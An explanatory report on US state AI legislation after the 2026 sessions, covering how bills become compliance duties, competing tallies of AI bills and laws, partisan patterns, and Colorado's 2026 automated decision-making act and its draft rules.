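# State AI regulation in the United States after the 2026 legislative sessions

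## How state AI law began and how a bill becomes a duty

State AI law in the United States consists of the statutes and rules on artificial intelligence that the states have made while Congress has passed no comprehensive law on the subject. Its subjects include video job interviews, health insurance denials, chatbots for teenagers and the safety plans of the largest AI companies. By the summer of 2026 there was enough of it that the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026), in its round-up of the year's legislative sessions, called AI regulation "no longer an emerging frontier but a mainstream compliance obligation". Ius Laboris, an international alliance of employment law firms, published the same text for foreign readers on July 30 as *AI regulation in the US* (2026).

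A compliance obligation is something a business has to plan for. Someone on the staff must know the rule, change a form or procedure, keep a record, and expect consequences if they neglect it. The firm's claim therefore holds only if legislatures have passed AI laws and the duties in them are already in effect. Those duties must apply to ordinary businesses, such as retailers, clinics and landlords, as well as to the few companies that build AI. An authority must also be ready to act on violations, and federal law must not override the state laws.

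The law firm Epstein Becker Green told clients in July that state AI laws on consumer transparency, health care and employment were already in effect, and that businesses "now face enforceable obligations that apply immediately". The firm cites no penalties, and it sells advice on meeting such obligations. Its claim was premature for at least one important class of law, which covers automated decisions. Colorado's law on these decisions, one of the firm's leading examples, would not bind any employer for another five months. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, put "the real start of the compliance era" for automated decision-making technology at the beginning of 2027.

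### Why states legislate, and when

The US Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and leaves the rest to the states, including a general power to legislate for their residents' health, safety and welfare. A state can therefore regulate hiring software without permission from Washington, just as it can license barbers. Where a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, the federal law prevails, which lawyers call preemption. There has been little federal law on AI to preempt state laws. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported for the Associated Press in June that Congress had stalled while the states pressed on. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order is not a statute. The privacy group EPIC goes further and argues that no president or agency can erase state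 AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is an advocate in this dispute and has contested every federal move towards preemption since that December.

Most state legislatures sit for only part of the year, and once a session adjourns, most new legislation has to wait for the next one. The *2026 Legislative Session Calendar* (2026) from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) lists 46 states with regular sessions in 2026. Thirty-six of those sessions ended by June 30, some of them very early. New Mexico's ran from January 20 to February 19, and Utah's ended on March 6.

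That supports the firm's statement that nearly 80 percent of legislatures had adjourned by June. But the percentage counts New Mexico and California equally. Of the five states Epstein Becker Green names as most active on AI (California, Colorado, Utah, Illinois and New York), only Colorado and Utah had finished. The Illinois and New York legislatures meet throughout the year, and California's could pass bills until August 31. The firm's page describes the 2026 cycle as "complete", but the version Ius Laboris published says "largely complete", which is more accurate.

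Much can also happen in California after a summer summary is published. Under the California State Assembly's *2026 Legislative Calendar* (2026), the governor had until September 30 to sign or veto bills the legislature passed in its last weeks, and bills enacted by October 2 generally take effect on January 1, 2027. The August deadline for passing bills applies only in election years, when the state constitution sets it. In odd-numbered years, legislative leaders pick a date in September, according to the California Budget & Policy Center, a research group.

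Four states, Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas, held no regular session in 2026. They can still hold special sessions on a stated subject. Colorado held one from August 21 to 26, 2025, and NCSL's *2025 Legislative Session Calendar* (2025) lists its subjects as the budget and AI. A bill can also survive adjournment. Most states work in two-year cycles, and 23 states let bills from 2025 carry over into 2026, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a tracking page from a government-relations firm. In another 21, sponsors had to reintroduce their bills.

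### From bill to duty

A bill begins when a legislator introduces it. A committee examines it and may amend it, and then each chamber votes. Every state but Nebraska has two chambers, and both must pass the same text before the governor signs or vetoes it. On average, fewer than 15 percent of bills become law, according to MultiState.

Colorado's bill on automated decisions went from introduction to signature in two weeks. The Colorado General Assembly's bill record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), shows that it was introduced in the Senate on May 1. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 on May 7, and the House passed an amended version 57 to 6 on May 9. The Senate accepted the changes on May 12, the day before the session closed. Governor Jared Polis then had 30 days to act on the bills on his desk, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024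 law*, and he signed this one on May 14. The pace is a little misleading because lawmakers had been trying to revise the state's earlier AI law since 2024.

The signature turned the bill into an enacted AI law, but businesses had no duties under it until its effective date. Even an official record can be misleading about that date. The legislature's page for the bill lists May 14, 2026, but Section 5 of the act itself, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), sets January 1, 2027 as the general effective date and applies the law to decisions made on or after that day. Only a few provisions took effect in May, including those that order the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, to write rules. A company that used the web page's date to plan its compliance would be seven and a half months early.

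Agencies use rulemaking to add detail where a statute is general. An agency publishes a draft, takes written comments, holds a hearing and adopts a final text. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page lists July 13 as the close of informal comments, August 11 as the date of the first draft and October 26 as the end of the formal comment period. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) scheduled the public hearing for October 26 as well. The Attorney General's office had planned to circulate a revised draft by September 23, but the revised draft that businesses responded to at the hearing is dated October 6.

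This left 67 days between the hearing and the day the duties take effect, and the final rules still had to be published in that time. On behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, or failing that, a grace period or staged dates. The attorney general's office had offered only a statement that it would at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations." The Chamber objected that this statement is not binding and does not define "egregious" or "intentional." Its argument for more time is reasonable for the rules but weaker for the law as a whole, because the statute had been public since May and contains the main duties.

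Enforcement comes last, and it also has a built-in delay. Under the Colorado act, if a violation seems curable, the attorney general must first send the business a notice and give it sixty days to fix the problem. The attorney general may skip this "right to cure" for knowing or repeated violations. If a company broke the law by oversight on January 1, 2027 and received its notice the same day, the state could not sue until early March, almost ten months after the governor signed the act.

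Courts can intervene at any point in this sequence. When the act was new, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gave the January date but noted that a pending legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI might delay it.

### Who has to comply: developers and deployers

Many state AI laws distinguish between developers and deployers. A developer builds an AI system or substantially modifies one. A deployer uses a system in its own operations, including one it bought from someone else.

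When a furniture retailer buys a software tool for ranking job applicants, the software company is the developer and the retailer is the deployer. Under a law like Colorado's, the software company must tell the retailer what the tool is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and where it is known to fail. The retailer must tell applicants that it uses such a tool, and has further duties to those it turns down. It cannot answer a complaint by blaming the vendor. This is the main practical point of the July claim, and Epstein Becker Green writes that a business that brings in a third party's tool is "the responsible party under most state laws". That slightly overstates the deployer's responsibility in Colorado, where the developer has duties of its own and, in a discrimination suit, the act divides fault between the two according to their share in the violation.

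The line between developer and deployer is less obvious when the retailer does some of the building. If its own engineers write a ranking tool that only the retailer uses, the retailer is only a deployer, because Colorado's definition of a developer excludes systems that a company develops for internal purposes and does not make available to others for such decisions. If the retailer later licenses the tool to an unrelated chain of shops, it becomes a developer as well. If a consultancy buys a program meant for sorting sales leads, reworks it to rank job applicants and sells the result, the consultancy becomes the developer. The firm that wrote the original program no longer counts as one, because somebody unconnected with it changed what the program was for.

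Even a strict AI law can leave almost every business in the country untouched if it binds only developers. Laws that bind deployers could make AI regulation an ordinary duty for businesses, and the first of these came well before today's AI.

### The laws before 2026

Illinois passed the country's first law on AI in job interviews in 2019. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act*, an employer that asks applicants to record video interviews and uses AI to analyze the recordings must tell them beforehand, explain how the analysis works and get their consent. The act became law on August 9, 2019, according to LegiScan's *IL HB2557* (2019), and took effect on January 1, 2020. It would now be called a deployer law, though it does not use the word "deployer". It covers only video interviews, so the furniture retailer's tool falls outside it if the tool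 ranks only written applications. The act as passed named no enforcing agency and set no penalty, so it met only some of the conditions for a compliance obligation.

Utah followed in 2024 with the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which can make a business liable under consumer protection law if it uses generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, without properly disclosing it. The act also set up a state office for AI policy. The Utah State Legislature's *S.B. 149 Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) shows that the bill was introduced on January 26, that nobody in either chamber voted against it, and that the governor signed it on March 13. The duties began on May 1, seven weeks later. The National Law Review's *Utah Enacts First AI-Focused Consumer Protection Legislation in US* (2024) called Utah the first state with a major AI statute for private business, though Illinois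 had been regulating private employers' use of AI for four years.

Colorado's law of the same year, Senate Bill 24-205, was far more ambitious. It aimed to protect people from discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems in jobs, housing, credit and other important areas of life, and was billed as the country's first "comprehensive AI law", according to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The 2026 act replaced it before it took effect, so nobody ever had to comply. For two years, the best-known state AI law in the United States imposed no duty on anybody, and any argument that infers the burden on business from a list of signed bills has to account for that case.

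In 2025 the leading states began regulating particular products. California, with Senate Bill 243, and New York each passed a law on companion chatbots, which can sustain a personal relationship with a user. The laws aim to ensure that users know they are talking to a machine and that operators have a plan for users who talk about suicide. Maine, New Hampshire and Utah also passed chatbot laws that year, according to *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

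California and New York were also the first states to legislate on catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act are transparency laws that require the companies training such models to publish how they manage these risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Both laws regulate only developers, so they don't apply to the furniture retailer. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on the understanding that it would be amended to be nearly identical to California's law, but the amendment was still pending at the end of 2025.

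## What the counts of bills, laws and states measure

New York enacted that amendment in 2026. The law firm Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the RAISE Act and its amendment as separate enacted laws, although an AI company has only one set of duties to follow. Counts of state AI laws differ enormously because they depend on choices like this one.

### The rival tallies

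The largest figures for 2026 are counts of bills that legislators introduced, whether or not they passed. Disruptive Competition Project's *Halfway Through 2026* (2026) cites one from NCSL. Another appears in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, an advocacy group for startups. Engine gives no source for its number, but it matches a count that MultiState had published by March. The website Longterm Wiki has a copy of MultiState's count.

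Counts of enacted laws are far smaller than counts of bills. The most useful is in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026), published on July 6 by the director of New York University's Center on Technology Policy. The law firm Orrick keeps a running total of state AI laws from all years in its *AI Law Center* (2026). *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, used a much narrower rule and counted only bills that could affect private companies' AI.

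| Counter | As of | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSL, relayed by Disruptive Competition Project | Summer 2026 | More than 1,300 bills | Bills addressing AI, from health care to elections |
| MultiState, copied by Longterm Wiki | March 2026 | 1,561 bills in 45 states | Anything "AI-related" |
| Engine | Around June 2026 | More than 1,500 bills in 45 states | "AI-related" bills, no definition given |
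| Brennen | July 1, 2026 | 109 AI laws in 29 states | Enacted laws; 28 data center laws counted separately |
| Brennen | July 1, 2025 | 121 AI laws in 39 states | The same; 27 data center laws |
| Brennen | End of 2025 | 159 AI laws in 46 states | The same; 37 data center laws |
| MultiState | End of 2025 | 1,208 bills in 50 states, 145 laws | Anything "AI-related" |
| Gluck and colleagues | 2025 | 210 bills in 42 states | Bills that could affect private-sector AI |
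| Orrick | April 2026 | More than 200 laws | All years together |

NCSL's summer figure is lower than MultiState's from March, even though the number of bills introduced in a session cannot fall. Either NCSL's number was already out of date or NCSL has a stricter rule for what counts as an AI bill. MultiState's rule is certainly loose. It tracks bills for hundreds of clients with different interests, and its total includes bills on study groups, funding to teach people to use AI, self-driving cars and facial recognition. Counts limited to the private sector also disagree. According to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, NCSL found 589 such bills in 2025, up from 86 in 2023. The 2025 figure is nearly three times what Gluck and colleagues found for the same year.

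These numbers matter in the argument over federal preemption. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, cited "1,200" state AI bills as evidence that fifty states were taking fifty different approaches. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a think tank, replied in a policy memo that few such bills become law, citing MultiState's count of 136 enacted out of 1,136 in 2025. The reply is sound because a bill has no legal force unless it is enacted.

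### How many bills become law

Brennen's 109 laws are 7 or 8 percent of the 2026 bills, depending on the bill count. That share is too low for the full year because several legislatures were still sitting when he counted. His total grew by 38 AI laws in the second half of 2025. If the second half of 2026 adds as many, the year will end with about 147 laws, or 9 to 11 percent of the bills.

MultiState's figures suit this calculation better because the firm applies one definition to both bills and laws. In 2025, 136 of 1,136 bills became law, or 12 percent. (MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) gives the share as 10 percent, which is an arithmetic error.) In 2024, 99 of 635 passed, or nearly 16 percent. These percentages are slightly low because legislators in New York and several other states often introduce the same measure in both chambers, and MultiState counts each New York pair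 as two bills but only one law. Roughly one AI bill in ten becomes law, perhaps a little more, which is not far from the average for bills on any subject.

A bill's odds of becoming law depend heavily on the state. Across all subjects, Colorado enacted 436 of the 626 bills introduced in 2026, while New Jersey had enacted 280 of 9,742 by August 17, according to the *2026 State Session Recap Report* from the policy-data company FiscalNote (van Erven, 2026). A compliance officer therefore has good reason to read a Colorado bill the day it appears, but can usually wait safely for a committee to act on a New Jersey bill.

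In the same FiscalNote report, "digital" laws, a category that covers AI, privacy and online platforms, made up only 2.1 percent of enacted bills, or 203 of about 9,800. The report counted bills from the 15 states that enacted the most bills of any kind, a group that excludes California and Illinois. Four of the 15 (Texas, Montana, North Dakota and Nevada) had no regular session in 2026, so van Erven used their 2025 figures, which account for nearly a third of the bills. An AI model assigned each bill to a single category by its main subject, so the digital count leaves out some AI laws. For example, a law on AI in hiring went under employment, and a law on AI in insurance denials went under health care.

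The 2.1 percent therefore includes laws that have nothing to do with AI and omits many that do. It shows only that technology is a small part of what legislatures do. Digital laws are scarce in these 15 states mainly because legislators introduce few bills whose main subject is digital. In the report's own data, between 20 and 36 percent of bills passed in each category, including digital. Those pass rates fit poorly with Van Erven's view that the 2.1 percent is also a sign that introductions run years ahead of enactments in new fields.

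### States that passed a law and states that have one

Brennen's count of 29 states covers those that enacted an AI law in the first half of 2026. Another ten states without one were still in session on July 1, so the 2026 total could reach at most 39, barring special sessions, compared with 46 in 2025. Some of the fall is because four states held no regular session in 2026, and at least two of them, Texas and Nevada, had passed AI laws the year before. Federal pressure may account for some of the rest, though Pluribus News' *States keep passing AI laws despite Trump's push to stop patchwork* (2026) concluded that the pressure had changed the kinds of law more than the number.

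California was among the ten still in session. It has since enacted several AI bills, according to CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology and communications companies. That brings the 2026 total to at least 30 states. When CCIA announced its *2026 Artificial Intelligence Landscape Report* on December 1, it said that nearly every state with an active session had introduced AI legislation, but the announcement gives no total of bills or laws. The NYU center publishes its annual count in December, so a full-year figure for 2026 is due soon.

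The phrase "more than 30 states regulating AI" has no clear origin. Epstein Becker Green's July wrap-up gives no number of states, and the NYU figure that month was just under 30. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) gives the nearest match, reporting that 38 states enacted roughly 100 laws in 2025. That is close to NYU's count for July 2025 and well below its count for December, so it may be a midyear figure that was never updated. Another possible source is a Brookings Institution count of 34 states, which the blog The Weaker Party reposted in *From Brookings* (2026), but it covers states that were studying AI through special groups or standing committees rather than regulating it.

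The figure of "more than 30" states with some kind of AI law is too low. If 46 states enacted one in 2025 alone, at least 46 have one now, barring repeals. Some of those laws, such as Colorado's act on automated decisions, are not yet in effect.

Running totals show how many AI laws states have better than annual counts do, but they depend just as much on what counts as an AI law. Orrick listed more than 160 state AI laws in January 2026 and more than 200 in April. NYU counted 159 for 2025 alone. Since Orrick's January total also covers all earlier years, the firm must leave out many laws that NYU includes.

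### What counts as an AI law

In 2026 Washington's legislature removed a tax exemption for replacement equipment in data centers, which house the servers that run AI and most other online services. The owner pays the same tax whether the servers run a chatbot or a payroll system. Brennen is right to count data center laws separately from AI laws, and the combined total of 137 is not a count of "AI laws".

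For about 15 years, state data center laws mostly offered tax incentives. In 2026, both Republican-run and Democratic-run states began to impose conditions, as Brennen describes. Oklahoma ordered electric companies to design rates that make very large customers pay the costs they cause, including any that remain if they leave. Alabama gave its Public Service Commission a process for reviewing large power contracts, Idaho limited where data centers may buy cooling water, and Maine excluded data centers from a tax exemption for business equipment. Maine's legislature also passed a moratorium on data centers, which the governor vetoed. A moratorium bill in New York was awaiting the governor's decision in early July. These laws matter to utilities, residents and data center builders, but they require nothing of a furniture retailer that buys hiring software.

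A law that sets up a study is even harder to count as regulation. Virginia's House Bill 797 directs a legislative commission to examine whether the state could recognize independent verification organizations, private bodies that would assess AI systems against a standard. The bill imposes no duty on any company, but Steptoe lists it under "Restrictions on Developers and Deployers." In MultiState's 2025 list, 26 of the 136 laws contained no mandate for anyone. They did things like create a task force or permit the testing of self-driving cars.

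MultiState classed 65 of the 136 laws, or 48 percent, as laws on deepfakes, by far the largest group. Deepfakes are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of people. A law that makes it a crime to share a sexual deepfake is plainly about AI, but it applies to the person who shares the image, and an ordinary business needs no new procedure to comply. A few of these laws do impose duties on businesses. Texas requires AI apps and websites that host deepfakes to take down sexual ones within 72 hours of a reasonable request, so a company that runs such a site needs staff to handle complaints.

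A count of AI laws can also miss relevant privacy laws. Some of these restrict profiling, the automated use of personal data to judge or predict something about a person, and may never mention artificial intelligence. If the furniture retailer scores its customers to decide who gets a discount, such a law could oblige it to let them opt out. *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) treats privacy and AI as separate categories, and Disruptive Competition Project reports that in 2026 states with privacy laws were revisiting their provisions on automated decisions. The standard tallies therefore probably omit some rules that bind ordinary businesses while including many that do not.

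The number of laws that put a duty on private businesses that build or use AI is the useful measure of whether AI regulation has become a compliance obligation. MultiState found that 26 of the 136 laws from 2025, or 19 percent, did this. Another 19 bound only public bodies, such as a California law requiring police to disclose when AI helped write a report. Of the 26, 15 applied to deployers in a single field or use, most often health care. MultiState classed just one as a broad duty on deployers, and it only extended Utah's 2024 act to July 2027.

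The share has probably risen since. By July 1, 2026, Brennen had counted 14 laws on companion chatbots and similar products and at least six on health insurers' use of AI. Together that is at least 20 laws, not far below MultiState's total for all of 2025. Brennen and MultiState may classify laws differently, but companies could still face more requirements in a year with slightly fewer AI laws.

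### Which states lead

Epstein Becker Green names California, Colorado, Utah, Illinois and New York as the most active states but does not give a number of laws for any of them. Steptoe's five leaders are California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Virginia. CCIA names California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York among the most active in 2026, while CCIA (2025) singled out California, New York and New Hampshire. Only California and New York appear on all four lists.

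Massachusetts is on the list because of its bills. Steptoe's tracker, which covers selected topics, showed no enacted Massachusetts law in early August and listed several of the state's disclosure bills as failed. The only enacted Virginia law it showed was the study of verification organizations. Firms that warn clients about possible new laws have reason to watch such states, but such a list is a poor guide to current legal duties.

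Texas would rank near the top by number of laws. New York introduced the most AI legislation in 2025 but Texas passed the most, according to Brookings tracking reposted by The Weaker Party. Of the 26 laws that MultiState found to bind private developers or deployers, California had eight, Texas four, New York, Utah and Nevada two each, Colorado and Illinois one each, and Connecticut none. Colorado has been more active since 2021 than its 2025 total suggests. DU CAID, a research group at the University of Denver, counts 13 core AI laws there since 2021, including four from 2024.

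The firm's list makes more sense as a list of states that were among the first to pass a particular kind of AI law. Illinois was again among the first in 2026 with Senate Bill 315, which adds yearly outside audits to the safety duties that California and New York had already imposed on frontier developers.

Ranking states by how many businesses their laws cover produces yet another order. A frontier safety law can be very important to the public while applying to only a handful of companies. Colorado's act will apply to many more businesses, including employers, lenders and landlords. Texas's main AI statute, House Bill 149, applies broadly, but legislators removed many of its private-sector duties before passing it. The remaining provisions are mostly prohibitions, such as bans on using AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully, and a plaintiff cannot prove intent to discriminate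 merely by showing that a system affected one group more than another. A business that already avoids the prohibited conduct may have little to change.

Connecticut arguably belongs on the 2026 list. That year it adopted rules on workplace AI, disclosure when AI plays a part in layoffs, chatbots and algorithmic pricing, so its laws affect several kinds of ordinary business. They matter less to frontier developers than Engine suggests when it describes Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 as regulating them. According to Brennen, the state took only one narrow piece of the California and New York model, protection for employees who report problems. Texas had no regular session in 2026, so it doesn't belong on a list of that year's most active sessions, but any company operating there has to take its 2025 laws into account.

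### Party patterns

Republican and Democratic states passed AI laws at similar rates in 2026. By July 1, 61 percent of states where Republicans held the governorship and both legislative chambers (a "trifecta") had enacted one, against 69 percent of states with a Democratic trifecta, according to Brennen. Republicans had 23 trifectas in 2026 and Democrats 16, so the percentages correspond to 14 and 11 states. Three of the Republican states (Texas, Montana and North Dakota) held no regular session. Without them, the Republican figure is 14 of 20, or 70 percent, about the same as the Democratic figure.

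Republican and Democratic states also legislated on more of the same subjects than before. In 2025 only California and New York, both under Democratic control, passed companion chatbot laws. In 2026 eight Republican trifecta states and six Democratic ones passed these or similar laws. Republican-led Iowa and Democratic-led Washington both restricted health insurers' use of AI, and Republican-led Nebraska and Democratic-led Connecticut both acted on algorithmic pricing. This surprised Brennen and colleagues at NYU, who had predicted in their 2025 report that the divide between red and blue states on technology would keep deepening.

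Agreement on subjects has not led to more bipartisan sponsorship. Of the AI laws enacted in the first half of 2026, 31 percent had sponsors from both parties, compared with 32 percent in 2025. The share with primary sponsors from both parties fell from 11 to 7 percent. Safety laws for frontier developers are still a Democratic effort, and only California, New York and now Illinois have enacted them.

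## Colorado's law on automated decisions about people

Colorado's act on automated decisions, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies across fields, while most state laws that bind private deployers cover a single field or product. It replaces a 2024 law that went much further, and the change is the clearest sign of how far states have backed away from a general duty to prevent discrimination by AI.

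### What the 2024 act would have required

The 2024 act targeted "algorithmic discrimination", which occurs when the use of an AI system leads to people being unlawfully treated worse because of their race, age or another protected trait. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect the public from it. For developers, this duty would have covered "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" arising from the intended and contracted uses of their systems, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *A Bill for an Act*, a proposal to postpone the law.

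Reasonable care is the standard in negligence cases, and a company can fall short of it without meaning any harm. If a bank's scoring system refused older applicants more often than their finances warranted, the bank would have had to show that it had done enough to look for the problem. The act required risk-management programs and yearly impact assessments, which are written studies of what a system does and whom it might harm. Developers that followed the act and the attorney general's rules would have been presumed to have used reasonable care. The act also had a safe harbor tied to two published standards for managing AI risk, according to GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor.

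These duties were to start on February 1, 2026. A bill from the August 2025 special session delayed them to June 30, 2026, and the repeal came less than seven weeks before that date. In the meantime, Governor Polis's AI Policy Working Group wrote a replacement, code-named KILO. DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* describes KILO as a move from the European Union's style of AI regulation, which requires companies to manage risks in advance, to the disclosure model of state privacy laws.

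### What each side got

Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* explains that the 2026 act drops the 2024 act's duty of reasonable care, risk programs, impact assessments and requirement to report to the attorney general. The new act still divides duties between developers and deployers, and it covers largely the same kinds of decision. The 2024 act already required that people be given reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct their data and an appeal to a human. The 2026 act keeps these requirements in a new form, with a thirty-day deadline for the explanation and a definition of meaningful human review.

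The terms may explain why both sides could accept the compromise. Businesses escaped yearly paperwork and an open-ended duty whose limits only litigation would have settled. Consumer advocates gave up a stronger law, which legislators had already postponed and xAI was fighting in court, in exchange for rights that an individual can use against a business of any size. Legislators of all views also faced a deadline, because the old law would have taken effect on June 30 if they had done nothing. The lopsided votes in both chambers are consistent with a compromise that almost everyone preferred to no deal, though few were enthusiastic about it.

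The compromise makes discrimination harder to detect, because an explanation covers one decision about one person, whereas an impact assessment covers a system's effects on groups. If a bank's scoring system refuses qualified applicants over sixty at twice the rate of younger ones, each refused applicant may receive an accurate, ordinary reason, such as a short credit history, and none of them can see the pattern. Discrimination law still applies to the bank, but the new act does not require the bank to look for the pattern. Texas had moved in the same direction in 2025 with House Bill 149.

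### Which decisions the act covers

The act applies to a tool if the tool is automated decision-making technology (ADMT) and its output materially influences a consequential decision.

ADMT is technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The definition covers simple scoring formulas as well as large language models. The act excludes tools that people use solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. The law firm Seyfarth also lists scheduling, customer-service triage, advertising and search as excluded functions.

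The word "solely" is important for current AI products. A program that condenses six months of an applicant's bank statements into one page for a loan officer is outside the act. If the page also calls the applicant's income "erratic", the program has probably produced an inference, which the attorney general's August draft defined as any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion". Language models readily add such remarks, so a lender that relies on the exclusion needs to check its summaries for them.

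A consequential decision concerns a person's access to, eligibility for or pay in education, employment, housing, financial or lending services, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits. Zweifel-Keegan points out that the act also covers offering people different prices or terms if the differences are reasonably likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access. A landlord who uses software to demand a much larger deposit from one tenant may therefore have made a consequential decision without refusing anyone.

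An output materially influences a decision if it is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision and affects the outcome. The act lists ways an output can affect the outcome, including by ranking, scoring or recommending. According to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework to Replace*, this standard is harder to meet than the 2024 act's "substantial factor" test. An AI system could meet the earlier test by assisting with a decision that it was capable of altering.

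The act applies to nonprofits and has no exemption for small businesses. It exempts specified entities to the extent that they comply with other legal obligations.

### What developers and deployers must do

Suppose the furniture retailer offers its own credit card and buys a program that scores applicants at the checkout. The developer must give the retailer the documents on the program's purpose, training data and limits, as well as instructions for using it and for having a human review its results. The developer must also report material updates. The act also bans certain indemnity clauses, which limits how far the two companies can shift liability by contract.

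The Colorado attorney general's office spelled out these duties in its August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*. Developers would have to name the types of decision for which a program is unsuitable and, as appropriate, explain how to find the main factors behind an output. They could withhold trade secrets but would have to cite their legal authority to do so. A company that builds another firm's model into its own product would have to pass that firm's documents on to its own customers. The office also asked the public whether developers should have to disclose their test results, or state that they had run no tests.

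Before using the program on anyone, the retailer must give clear and conspicuous notice that it does so. A prominent public notice satisfies this requirement if customers can readily find it where they deal with the business, so a sign at the checkout and a line on the application page might be enough.

If the program materially influences a refusal, the retailer has thirty days to send the applicant a plain-language description of the decision and the program's role in it. The retailer must also explain how to get more information and how to use the rights to data, correction and human review. The same duties apply if the business ends a service, materially reduces access to it or offers materially worse terms.

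The August draft would require businesses to explain their decisions in detail. Citing "internal standards" would not be enough to explain a refusal, but citing a credit score and length of employment would. If the reason was a risk score, the business would have to tell the applicant the number and the data behind it. In one example, a tenant who paid a doubled deposit is told that the system rated the risk of property damage at 82 out of 100. A business that could not explain how the program had influenced its decision would break the rule. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* covers this requirement under the heading "Ignorance Won't Save Employers", and the requirement applies equally to lenders. A retailer whose vendor cannot explain a score would risk a violation every time it refused someone based on that score.

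Lenders already send notices of refusal under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Fair Credit Reporting Act. Under the August draft, those notices would also meet Colorado's requirement if the lender sent them within thirty days and added instructions for getting more information and exercising rights under Colorado law. A bank that sends a delinquent card account to collections based on a prediction, without a federal notice, would have to write the full explanation Colorado requires.

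#### Access, correction and human review

Applicants can ask for the personal data that went into the decision and correct what is wrong. Crosman (2026) reported in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account. An applicant can correct a wrong salary, but not an opinion, a prediction or the score itself. Under a rule added in the August draft, the applicant's word would be enough to establish an error if the business got the data from another source, such as a broker, and has no documents to support it.

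Applicants can also ask for meaningful human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the result. The August draft would also require a reviewer other than the original decision-maker where feasible. The reviewer could not use ADMT for help and would have 45 days to finish. The business would have to prove that a review was not commercially reasonable. The draft would presume that a review was reasonable if the harm was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing.

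The value of this right depends on what the reviewer considers, as two examples in the draft show. In one, software predicts that a tenant will not pay rent, partly because of lease violations that an investigation had cleared the tenant of. The reviewer has to weigh that new evidence. In the other, a shop refuses a customer a store card, as the furniture retailer might. The reviewer checks that the program worked, sees a credit score below the cut-off and confirms the refusal without looking at any other evidence. That review can catch a malfunction, but it doesn't help a customer who thinks the cut-off itself is unreasonable.

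Developers and deployers must keep compliance records for at least three years. The August draft proposed that records of human reviews include the reviewer's identity and training, the times, the evidence available and a written justification.

### The presumption of material influence

Every duty that follows a refusal applies only if the tool materially influenced the decision. That is hard to prove, because the evidence is the decision-maker's thinking and the business's files. The August draft therefore had the state presume material influence if the tool's output concerned the individual, the decision-maker saw the output (or saw only data the tool had screened) before or while deciding, and the output was consistent with the outcome. The business could rebut the presumption with evidence.

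The Colorado Department of Law asked the public to choose between two standards. The stricter one, Standard 1, treated a factor as de minimis only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". A business could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker had recorded a judgment before seeing the output, or had applied a documented cut-off that determined the result regardless of the output. Under the looser Standard 2, any factor that was not "substantial" could count as de minimis. A business could rebut the presumption by showing that someone with authority and expertise had independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome.

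The privacy law blog Byte Back (2026) judged that Standard 2 would make it easier for businesses to avoid the act. SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's trade association, asked the department to adopt that standard and strengthen it. It also wanted the rules to specify that software does not materially influence a decision by flagging a case for human review. That is reasonable if the reviewer considers the case afresh, but less so if the flag makes the reviewer suspicious.

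The October 6 draft adopted Standard 2 and kept the presumption, according to Crenshaw, who wrote the US Chamber of Commerce's comments on it. The choice favored business and stretches the wording of the act, which Standard 1 follows more closely. "De minimis" ordinarily means trivial, and a factor can be well short of substantial without being trivial.

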